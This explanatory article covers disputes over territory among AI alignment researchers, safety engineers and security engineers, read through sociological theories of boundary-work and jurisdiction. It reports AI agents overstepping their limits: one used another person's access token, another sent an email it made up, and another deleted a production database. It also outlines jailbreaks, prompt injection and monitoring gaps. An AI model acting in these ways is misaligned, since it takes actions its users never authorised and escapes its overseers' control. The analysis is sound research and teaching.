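# Boundary disputes between the AI safety, alignment and security engineering communities

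## Which groups claim AI safety, and what do they work on?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Alignment researchers, safety engineers and computer security engineers all claim part of this work, and they dispute the boundaries between their parts. The groups formed at different times and around different kinds of failure, so they often see different problems in the same event.

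Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an example in its February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff were trying the model out as an agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. One of them asked it to make a pull request, a routine proposal to change shared code, on GitHub. The model had no GitHub login and could have asked the user for one. Instead it searched an internal system, found an access token, which works like a password for software, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to someone else.

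An alignment researcher wants to know why the model did this. Training may have rewarded finished tasks so strongly that the model learned to ignore whether it had permission, and a clearer instruction might have stopped it. Anthropic's staff ran experiments of this sort and found that better instructions reduced the behavior in coding work. When they gave the model impossible tasks in a graphical interface, it often improvised, even when its instructions discouraged this. For instance, when it could not find an email to forward, it wrote and sent one itself.

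A security engineer starts with the misplaced token, a working credential that an intruder could have found next. The usual remedies, which don't depend on the model's motives, are to revoke the token, issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and limit the agent's access to what its task requires.

A safety engineer assumes that models will err and that people will misplace passwords, and asks what safeguards were in place to stop those errors from causing an accident. Anthropic had some monitoring. A second model checked a sample of about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took in internal coding work, and staff reported odd behaviour. The safety engineer would ask why the second model didn't check the other 90%, and why it checked actions only after they were taken.

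Anthropic reports no damage from that episode. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a similar one in April 2026 that did cause damage. An agent built on the same model was working for PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, when it hit a credential problem in a test environment. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage at the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live customer database and its backups. Railway later restored the data.

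Specialists in each field can find a cause in the PocketOS incident. The agent broke explicit safety rules in its configuration, and a stray token could erase a production database. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, Railway's system asked for no confirmation and kept the backups so close to the data that both were lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists the case under both "safety" and "robustness & digital security".

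The groups also differ in where they work and what they make.

| | Alignment researchers | Safety engineers | Security engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed around | Fears about future AI more capable than people | Accidents in aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works | Break-ins and malicious software |
| Venues | The web forums LessWrong and AI Alignment Forum, preprint servers, machine-learning conferences | Standards committees, accident inquiries, engineering journals | Hacker and academic conferences, public warnings about software flaws |
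| Employers | AI companies, donor-funded non-profits, universities | Manufacturers, plant operators, regulators | Software and cloud companies, banks, governments |
| Typical product | An experiment on how a model behaves, or a training method | A safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | A threat model: a statement of who might attack a system, with what means and to what end |
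| Typical question | Why does the model do this, and would it do it unobserved? | Which ordinary failures could combine into an accident, and what would interrupt them? | Who could abuse this, and what could they reach? |

### The alignment community

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is a failure to do so. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in the AI publication Transformer, traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. He also founded LessWrong, a primary hub of the discussion for over a decade, according to *From paperclips to bombs*. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the field's best-known thought experiment, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses every available resource to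 do so. Until quite recently, most academics considered the subject fringe.

AI safety gained a technical programme in 2016 with the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists that paper's five problems. Negative side effects are the damage a system does while pursuing its goal. Reward hacking is scoring well without doing what the score should measure. Scalable oversight is supervising work that people cannot check in full. Safe exploration is letting a system try things without causing harm. Robustness to distributional shift is staying reliable when conditions differ from those in training. The borrowed token is a reasonably good example of a negative side effect, and none of the five problems requires a superhuman machine.

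Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good and that took up AI risk early. Its best-known funder in this area, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving. AI safety researchers work at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic or at non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and some move between the two. For example, a founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, came from the leading AI companies.

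The AI safety community publishes quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years anywhere else. So researchers post preprints, or write on LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, newcomers must first earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Original research earns more prestige than building organisations, according to the insider essay *AI safety undervalues founders*.

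Faster research gets less outside checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, third-party audit or outside attack test of its central claim. Nine did discuss their remaining risks or limits. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and Navaie's confidence interval allows a true rate of independent checking as high as 28%.

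*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University, is the main scholarly study of the AI safety community. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. The project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily through a philanthropy called the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed recalled in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team started with this fund to find out who worked on AI safety. They met people trained in computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, and some from philosophy and physics. Many of these people had read the same few books.

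The method was an analysis of four "core sites", as Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, calls them in its summary:

- Online community-building: web forums and career-advice services draw in newcomers and steer them towards jobs in the field.
- Forecasting: members estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe.
- Research papers: members share work on the forums, often without peer review, and build on one another's results very quickly.
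- Prize competitions: funders offer money for work on questions the community thinks important.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these practices reinforce one another and that members carry the resulting ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The community has no clear boundary. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to buy a semester free of teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

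The study started from an effective altruist donor, so it was naturally going to find effective altruists, and Ahmed is an open critic who regards much of the alarm about AI as hype. But Transformer, which is funded by the same philanthropic network, describes the same tight circle of funders, forums and friendships, so Ahmed's hostility alone does not explain the findings. They are out of date in one respect, because alignment is now a popular subject in ordinary computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

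The AI safety community is still small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025, estimated that 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate was based on a list of known organisations, and a reader soon pointed out some that were missing. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) suggested more loosely that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Both figures depend on who is counted, and a cloud engineer who restricts what an agent's token can do would probably appear in neither.

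### Safety engineers

Safety engineering is the older discipline that prevents accidents in aircraft, industrial plants, vehicles and similar systems by analysing hazards. Many of its rules followed disasters. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after staff had bridged a gap between reactors with a makeshift pipe. In 1979 a stuck valve and misleading instruments led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1988 the night shift on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve, and the resulting fire destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. The public inquiry led Britain to require a safety case from the operator of every offshore installation.

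Blaming whoever started the pump would not have prevented the next fire. A safety engineer takes roughly the same view of why the model took the token. The question may be worth answering, but the organisation needs protection that works whatever the answer is.

This history produced strict standards. Navaie notes that commercial aircraft are designed for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators demand redundancy, several layers of defence and continuous auditing of the assumptions behind the safety case. Navaie wants AI researchers to match their evidence to the severity of the possible harm in the same way, but warns against copying aviation's numerical target. AI has no long accident record from which to calculate failure rates and no settled list of the ways it can fail, and its behaviour does not stay constant. Unlike an aircraft part, an advanced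 model may also behave well only while someone is testing it. Even so, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that the idea of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering is gaining ground.

### Security engineers

Security engineering protects systems and information against adversaries. In November 1988 a program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Incident response became a profession, with routines for containing an attack, finding out how the intruder got in and closing the hole. Customs for disclosing vulnerabilities developed alongside it. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes.

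This work differs from safety engineering because it has to account for an adversary. Corrosion in a plant's pipes is accidental, but an attacker searches for the least guarded valve and changes method once the defenders close one route. A failure that would almost never happen by chance may therefore happen as soon as someone wants to cause it.

Language models are open to new kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user uses input to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. One technique is to show the model a forged conversation in which it has already cooperated. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to this, though less so than other models. In prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the person using it. The *International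 AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt injection succeeded less often as developers improved their training methods. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker, although the groups disagree about what else the term covers.

This work looks older or newer depending on where its history begins. *Mind the Gap!* begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and presents AI security as a related field that adapts AI safety's concerns to present-day systems. A security engineer could just as easily begin in 1988 and treat attacks on language models as the latest in a long series.

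### AI ethics, and people in more than one group

Scholars of AI ethics also claim AI safety. Ahmed pointed out on Overthink that, long before a community took the name "AI safety", researchers were studying hiring software that learned from the CVs of mostly white men, and face recognition that led police to arrest the wrong person. Some resent the newer usage. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, accused the effective altruism movement of driving the research agenda and feeding a race to spread harmful systems.

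Politicians have taken up the complaint too. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) recalls that the American vice-president Kamala Harris asked at the 2023 summit in Britain whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. When Hendrix asked for an alternative to grand visions of superintelligence, Jenna Burrell, who studies AI as a social scientist, proposed a return to traditional engineering, advice that many safety engineers would recognise. She argued that people have a far better chance of understanding and controlling a system built for one job, such as diagnosing a disease.

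Many people belong to two groups at once or change groups over a career. Émile Torres, another of Hendrix's guests, spent years working on AI safety before turning to AI ethics. Alignment researchers use a security engineering method when they play the attacker against a model, and security engineers who want a model to resist prompt injection need help from the people who train it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17, admitting anyone who considered their research relevant to AI safety or ethics. It sorted participants into finer categories than safety and ethics because some disciplines might fit neither.

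Research agendas also mix the groups' work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places system safety assessment, the risk of losing control of AI and secure infrastructure for testing in a single chapter on risk assessment. Anthropic reported the borrowed token in its assessment of the model's alignment. In the same assessment, it reported that the model occasionally used overly broad permissions when narrow ones failed, a fault security engineers would recognise.

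## How do sociologists explain disputes over professional territory?

Doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists have argued about where their work ends and someone else's begins. Two sociological theories from the 1980s help explain such arguments. Thomas Gieryn studied what people say about their field when they want authority or money for it, and Andrew Abbott studied which group ends up doing the work.

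### Boundary-work

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, examined how scientists separate science from other kinds of thought in practice, when jobs, grants and places on the curriculum depend on it. He called this boundary-work. Philosophers had long looked for a feature that defines science, such as Karl Popper's falsifiability, which means that evidence could in principle prove a scientific theory wrong. In boundary-work, scientists emphasise selected features of science, such as its usefulness or rigour, to distinguish it from a rival in front of the public or politicians. They do this to expand into territory that others hold, to expel rivals who also call themselves scientists, or to protect their autonomy from outside control.

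Gieryn's example of expansion is John Tyndall, who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. British scientists then had few jobs and little public money. The church was one obstacle, since it kept science out of some curricula and claimed credit when the sick recovered after national days of prayer. Tyndall encouraged a test comparing one hospital's death rates before and after the country prayed for it, but nobody carried it out. When arguing against the church, he described science as practical and tied to observable facts.

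Engineers were also an obstacle for Tyndall, because many Britons believed that steam engines and telegraphs owed little to scientists. When he compared science with engineering, he described science as theoretical and valuable for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*. He said brewers had learned from experience how to make good beer but not why their methods worked, so they could not explain why a batch went sour. British public spending on civil research reached £2 million by 1914. Gieryn thinks arguments like Tyndall's helped, though he does not separate their effect from other causes. Tyndall lost at least one dispute with engineers. He had advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses since 1866, but he resigned in protest in 1882 because it preferred its engineers' advice.

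The case of expulsion comes from early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where George Combe promoted phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. Until about 1820, Combe had a popular reputation as a scientist. The city's anatomists and allies such as the philosopher William Hamilton argued that he was not one. They said he had religious and political aims, his theory was too vague to test, and he relied on popular opinion and ignored the experts.

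Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, so exact measurements were irrelevant. Combe lost the wider dispute. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a phrenological section. Scientists later adopted some of phrenology's ideas without admitting Combe to their ranks.

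Gieryn's third case, on autonomy, concerns secrecy. In 1982 members of the Reagan administration worried that American research was helping the Soviet military. That August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference in San Diego. In September a National Academy of Sciences panel issued a report that separated basic research at universities from the technology that others make from it. The panel blamed the leaks mainly on equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and recommended that the great majority of scientific communication stay free of government control. The same report also argued that America's technological lead depended on scientific research, and complained of flat federal funding. The panel thus linked basic research to technology when discussing funding, although it had separated them when discussing blame for the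 leaks. It did not clearly win, because by February 1983 the administration was reviewing how to control sensitive papers.

Gieryn does not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall chose whichever description suited the argument. In Gieryn's account, the alternative descriptions come from tensions inside a field, and people's interests guide their choice between them. Neither the tensions nor the interests explain the result alone, so a claim may be true even if it benefits the group making it. In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn examined disputes over cold fusion and organic farming and found no criterion that always separates science from non-science.

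### Jurisdiction

Abbott studies jurisdiction, a group's recognised claim to diagnose and treat a kind of problem. In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, Abbott (1998) rejected earlier sociologists' view that occupations rise to professional status by stages, as if on an escalator. The stages were a school, an association, examinations, a licence and a code of ethics. A licence does not protect an occupation when new knowledge changes its work, or when another occupation takes over part of it. In the early twentieth century, for example, American psychiatrists moved out of the mental hospitals and took over patients whom neurologists had been treating. Lawyers and accountants fought over who could advise clients on the new income tax, and neither side won. The clergy helped to create social work, but social workers then rejected them as amateurs.

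Abbott set out the full theory in *The System of Professions* (1988). A profession claims a problem through diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, its members decide which evidence matters and match the case to a type of problem they recognise. In treatment, they act on the problem. Inference is the reasoning they use to choose a treatment when the diagnosis does not make the right one obvious. The amount of inference affects how secure the claim is. If a job needs almost none, someone can write it down as a routine and give it to cheaper workers or a machine. If every case needs a great deal, outsiders may see no reason to trust the results.

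Abstract knowledge lets a profession take over new problems. Skill at operating one machine is useless once the machine is gone, but a general theory can be extended to new cases. Doctors have used their theory of disease to claim heavy drinking, obesity and restlessness in children as medical conditions. Some early psychiatrists went further and wanted to turn the whole criminal justice system into a mental health system. Alignment researchers and security engineers have similarly general ideas. Alignment researchers can treat almost any bad behaviour by a model as the pursuit of a wrong goal, and security engineers can treat almost any weakness as something an adversary could exploit. But a claim can be too broad to persuade people. When Combe claimed that phrenology held the key to all knowledge, he alarmed people in neighbouring fields and convinced few of them.

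*Evolving academic library specialities* (Cox and Corrall, 2013), which applies the theory to librarians, explains that groups compete for jurisdiction in the workplace, in public opinion and in the law. A group can win in one of these places and lose in another. Workplace boundaries tend to be the loosest, because colleagues pick up one another's tasks.

Abbott (1986), in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, studied complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England between 1870 and 1940 and in two American states between 1910 and 1950. American lawyers competed mainly with corporations, while English lawyers competed mainly with the state. The American lawyers also reached national agreements with rival groups, including debt collectors in 1937, estate agents in 1942 and accountants in 1944. Abbott gave these agreements little attention because they concerned legal and public claims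 and had little to do with what happened at work.

Disputes end in settlements, which are lasting or temporary arrangements for dividing or sharing a jurisdiction. Abbott distinguishes six kinds.

| Settlement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | One group does the work and keeps others out | Surgeons and surgery |
| Subordination | One group works under another's direction | Nurses under doctors, for much of their history |
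| Division of labour | Each group takes a different part of the work | English solicitors, who dealt with clients, and barristers, who argued in the higher courts |
| Intellectual | One group controls the theory while others do much of the practice | Psychiatrists and psychotherapy in mid-twentieth-century America |
| Advisory | One group may interpret or comment on work that another controls | Clergy who counsel hospital patients |
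| Division by client | Groups do similar work for different people | Psychiatrists with richer patients, social workers with poorer ones |

These settlements can break down. A profession with too little work for its members may start to serve clients it had left to others, as doctors periodically do in primary care.

Abbott also argued that expertise can reside outside people, in things such as standard legal forms and calculating machines or in organisations such as hospitals and large law firms. He considered organisations the greater threat to professions because outsiders often control them. Many alignment researchers and security engineers are employees, so the managers of an AI company can quickly move a problem from one team to another, whatever either team thinks.

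### Working together without agreement

Groups can cooperate even when they agree on little. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) studied a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, that depended on professional biologists, amateur naturalists, trappers and university administrators. A labelled animal skin was income to a trapper and ecological data to the museum's director. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that several groups use together but understand differently. Trappers could contribute to the museum without thinking like biologists, as long as they filled in the labels correctly. A safety case might be a boundary object in AI if engineers and AI researchers can use the same document while understanding it somewhat differently.

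The historian Peter Galison described a similar arrangement among physicists, which he called a trading zone. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders understood their work differently, but they developed a simplified common language to exchange results, much as traders from different peoples do. One of his examples was wartime radar research, which brought physicists and electrical engineers into the same laboratory.

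A boundary object can also hide a disagreement until somebody has to act on it. Two teams may sign a document that calls a model "safe" and discover only after an accident that they had promised different things.

### One disobedient agent, two diagnoses

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to sort its email and has instructed it never to send anything outside the firm. The agent then forwards a confidential contract to an unknown address. The firm's security team and an alignment team at the model's developer both investigate.

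| | Security team | Alignment team |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Access logs, the agent's permissions, the messages it read before it acted | The model's written reasoning, repeated runs with small changes, records of its training |
| Possible diagnoses | An outsider's hidden instructions; permissions wider than the task required | A habit that training rewarded by mistake; an instruction the model misunderstood |
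| Inference | One malicious message got through, so an attacker can probably write another that does | If the model disobeys more often when it appears to be unobserved, a clearer instruction will not be enough |
| Treatment | Block outgoing mail or require a person's approval | Retrain the model, reword the instruction, look for the same behaviour elsewhere |
| Sign of success | The contract cannot leave, whatever the model does | The model refuses to send the contract even when it can |

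Some of this disagreement would disappear once the teams compared evidence. If an email in the inbox contained hidden instructions to forward the contract, both teams would accept that an outsider had caused the leak. They could still disagree about whose problem it was, because each team has a concept general enough to cover the other's case. The alignment team might say that a well-trained model would not follow an outsider's instructions. If there was no outsider, the security team could treat the agent as an insider threat, its term for an employee who misuses legitimate access.

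The security team has a practical advantage because it can block outgoing mail within minutes, while retraining the model takes much longer. A manager who wants the problem fixed within hours will probably call security first, even if the model's training caused it. But the block protects only one firm, and the same model may be sorting email for thousands of others. The firm might end up with an advisory settlement, in which its security team runs the response and the developer's researchers advise.

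### Hackers and incident responders

Computer security has already been through this kind of contest. In the 1990s many people regarded hackers as vandals or criminals. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), describe how some of them became employable security experts during that decade, partly by establishing full disclosure, the practice of publishing security flaws openly. A select group also won legitimacy by dealing with journalists and popularising new terms, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle*, a summary of a talk on the same research. The "gray hat" of the talk's title is a hacker who is neither a criminal nor a conventional professional. Such labels are boundary-work because they separate employable hackers from the rest.

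Governments also take part in these disputes. *State hacking at the edge of code* applies boundary-work theory to the relationship between states and hackers. Officials help draw the line between criminal and legal hacking and also recruit hackers.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of security expertise, discussed on the podcast Human Centered how security experts show their skill by revealing that systems are insecure. Showing skill therefore often means criticizing somebody else's work, which may explain some of the friction when security researchers take an interest in a new technology.

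Slayton also studied the people who respond to computer break-ins. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) follows them from the internet worm of 1988 to the early 2000s. They worked as experts without a licence and, at first, without much specialised knowledge. Some of the first staff at the American response centre set up after the worm had no experience of computer security, and a guide from the late 1990s advised new teams that following procedures mattered far more than technical experience.

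They did control entry. Their international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, required a new team to be nominated by an existing member and approved by at least two-thirds of the steering committee. Slayton and Clarke emphasise trust, rather than the protection of members' jobs, in explaining this control. Response teams needed to exchange sensitive information about attacks, and a careless member could do real damage. During a worm attack in 1989, for example, experts at separate sites made small errors in their analyses and failed to notice that they were all studying the same program. Some later said that sharing information among trusted people would have sped up the response.

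Later events favour trust as the main explanation, because a guild would more likely have kept its competitors out. The newcomers that worried the founders were commercial teams, and by September 1996 these teams made up 39% of the forum's 59 members, more than any other sector. Several founders later joined or started private companies.

### Telling a contest from a technical disagreement

These theories fit the AI groups imperfectly. Alignment research, safety engineering and AI security are not licensed professions. Abbott would not see this as a serious objection, since he thought control of the work mattered more than licences. Movement between the groups is harder to explain, because someone who has worked in both security and alignment may have no fixed side to defend.

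Cox and Corrall suggest that Abbott's preoccupation with competition may be peculiar to the 1980s. In his theory, talk of collaboration usually masks a claim to territory. Read that way, the theory is hard to refute, because both quarrels and cooperation seem to confirm it.

Some disputes are also simply about facts. One engineer may think that training can make a model resist nearly all malicious instructions, and another that a determined attacker will always find a way through. They disagree about how models behave, and they might do so even if they shared an office and a budget. Several kinds of evidence can help to tell such a disagreement from a contest over standing:

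- Whether a group's account of the problem changes with its audience. Tyndall described science differently when the rival changed. People with a technical disagreement should tell a funder, a regulator and a colleague much the same thing.
- Whether the two sides can name a result that would change their minds, and whether they do change them when it arrives. When Hamilton's measurements went against Combe, Combe changed his account of what kind of science phrenology was.
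- Whether the two sides would do anything differently. If both would install the same safeguards and they argue only about what to call them or who should run them, standing is probably at stake.
- Whether people keep their views when they change jobs. If security engineers who join alignment teams soon adopt their new colleagues' view of the boundary, technical evidence may have had little to do with it.
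- Whether a group claims the money for a problem and passes on the blame. The National Academy panel did something like this in 1982.

These explanations do not show which side is right. Edinburgh's anatomists were protecting their positions, but they were also correct that phrenology did not work. A dispute can be both a contest over territory and a technical disagreement, so it is often useful to ask how much of each it contains.

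The absence of a quarrel does not prove much either. In 1892 the president of England's Law Society observed that London's merchants had practically stopped taking their commercial disputes to the High Court and were using arbitrators instead. Abbott found little sign that the lawyers had fought back, so a search for complaints alone would have missed their loss of this jurisdiction.

Official documents need the same caution, because the lawyers' agreements had little effect on daily work. A policy that assigns a risk to the security team shows what the company has announced. A record of whom staff called when an agent misbehaved, and whose fix they used, would be better evidence of who handles the risk in practice.

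## What do the groups mean by "safety" and "security"?

Before a company can assign a risk to its safety or security team, someone has to decide which kind of risk it is. Several researchers have proposed definitions that could help. They agree on easy cases, such as a thief copying a model, but disagree on some of the most important ones. A definition also affects how much of the work each group can claim, so proposing one can be boundary-work even when the only aim is clarity.

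### Accidents and attacks

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) divides the two fields by intent. A safe AI system avoids causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, while a secure one withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Security problems therefore involve an asset worth protecting, an adversary and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

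Their example comes from computer networking. When Alice sends Bob a message, noise on the line may change a few characters. To guard against this, she sends a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something went wrong. The checksum doesn't stop Eve, who wants to alter the message, because Eve can calculate a new number for her own version. To stop her, Alice has to use a secret key in the calculation, so that only someone with the key can produce the right number. Alice therefore needs different tools against noise and Eve, even though both may do the same damage.

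A system can be safe without being secure, or secure without being safe. A self-driving car may drive well in normal conditions and still let a hacker take control of it. A medical model may keep patient records private and still give some groups of patients worse diagnoses.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes accidents from attacks, but it begins with what needs protection. Safety work protects the world from the system, and security work protects the system from malicious people. The paper puts toxic text, a car that hits a pedestrian and a rogue AI under safety, and poisoned training data under security. A security failure can also cause a safety failure, as when an attacker corrupts a system that then injures someone.

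The two kinds of threat also require different mathematics. A safety engineer can often treat the situations a system will meet as random draws from a fairly stable distribution, and choose the design with the lowest average loss. A security engineer expects an attacker to look for the worst situation, so chooses the design whose worst loss is smallest. Qi and colleagues describe this as a min-max game between attacker and defender.

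Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 100,000. Ordinary users will rarely encounter a miss. But someone who writes a program to submit 100,000 different harmful requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if each miss is independent of the others. A skilled attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need far fewer requests.

This difference helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics said that the bomb-making advice people extracted from jailbroken models was too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical part of the system, so an attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure regardless of how useful the answer is. They also expected such answers to become more dangerous as models improved. They disagree with people who dismiss guardrails that attackers can bypass, because those guardrails may still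 prevent a lot of accidental harm.

Other industries separated safety from security long ago. In the nuclear field, governments negotiated separately about accidents and about keeping malicious people away from nuclear material, and they developed different laws and information-sharing rules for each. By 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency was suggesting that the two communities work together more. American funders have drawn a similar line in AI. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the Defense Department's research agency funded such research.

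Researchers don't agree on which field contains the other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* focused on accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field. A 2021 research agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues counted many attacks on models as AI safety problems. Joseph Thacker, writing from the security side, treated AI safety as part of AI security. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, treats alignment, system safety and security as separate. Hendrycks and Thacker each made their own field the larger one, which is consistent with Gieryn's account of how scientists draw boundaries.

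Qi and colleagues worry that, because of this disagreement, academics may ask for "AI safety" rules and assume that these include security, while officials who are used to separating the two leave security out.

### Safety as any reduction of harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety much more widely. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. The harm can be bias, loss of privacy, misinformation or a catastrophe, and it can begin with an accident or an attack. The definition leaves out some moral questions about AI, such as who may legitimately hold power over others and what justice requires for people a system has already harmed.

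They think many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but use a narrower one in practice. Their evidence is mostly what people in the field have written about it:

- The Alignment Forum's welcome page says the site exists foremost because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced.
- Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, began an introduction to the subject with the fear that machines more intelligent than people might take control from them.
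- Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.
- Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in their 2021 agenda that they placed the "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

Other researchers narrow the field differently, by treating it as a branch of safety engineering. That would exclude philosophical work on what goals an AI system should have, and proposals to license the largest models.

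The quotations show that some prominent people use the narrow meaning, but not how common it is, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini picked examples rather than sampling the field. One of their examples of the wide meaning is also narrower than they suggest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* dealt with "unintended and harmful behavior" from poor design, and the word "unintended" excludes deliberate attacks.

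They then argue that the field should adopt the wide definition, first because it explains what existing research has in common. Most technical work consists of experiments on present-day models, and the results bear on small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such things.

Their second reason is that the wide definition would prevent more harm. They imagine three versions of the field. In the first, people choose research projects and expert advisers purely by how much harm these are likely to prevent. In the second, people consider only catastrophes from future systems, and in the third, only the methods of engineering. People in the second and third versions would overlook some useful projects and advisers, so the first should prevent more harm. One worry is that work on catastrophes would lose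 priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't.

The first reason is fairly convincing, but the comparison of the three versions is weaker because it assumes that the people in the first version can tell which projects will prevent the most harm. Such people gain nothing from restricting their choices, so the conclusion nearly follows from the assumption. Real funders know much less. A funder who supports only one kind of project may learn to judge it well, and this does no damage as long as others fund the rest.

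Their point about gatekeeping doesn't depend on that assumption. Two teams can run almost the same experiment on a present-day model, and under the narrow definition only the team that connects its result to future catastrophes is doing AI safety.

The wide definition would also bring much of security engineering into AI safety. An engineer who prevents prompt injection is reducing harm from an AI system, even if they have never used the term "AI safety". The definition would even classify identical work differently depending on the motive. Suppose two companies protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in the same way, one to keep them from terrorists and the other to keep them from competitors. If the definition covers practical work as well as research, only the first company is doing AI safety.

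### Has the word stretched?

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the meaning of "safety" has changed without recommending a definition of their own. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of words for harm. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by children against those with less power. The word later came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as bullying at work or online, and milder behaviour, including single or unintentional acts.

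Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the study of accidents and their prevention. Under its dominant definition, a system is safe if it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Some risk is usually unavoidable, and the acceptable level depends on the industry and the use. Harm to health has mostly meant death, bodily injury and severe psychological injury.

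They find that in AI the word has spread sideways to two new kinds of harm: systemic injustice, such as hiring software that discriminates, and existential risk, such as a permanent loss of control to a superintelligent system. It has also spread downwards to milder harms, such as the anxiety or low mood that chatbots and social media may cause. By this measure, people in AI ethics and people who worry about superintelligence have both stretched the word, though each tends to complain about the other.

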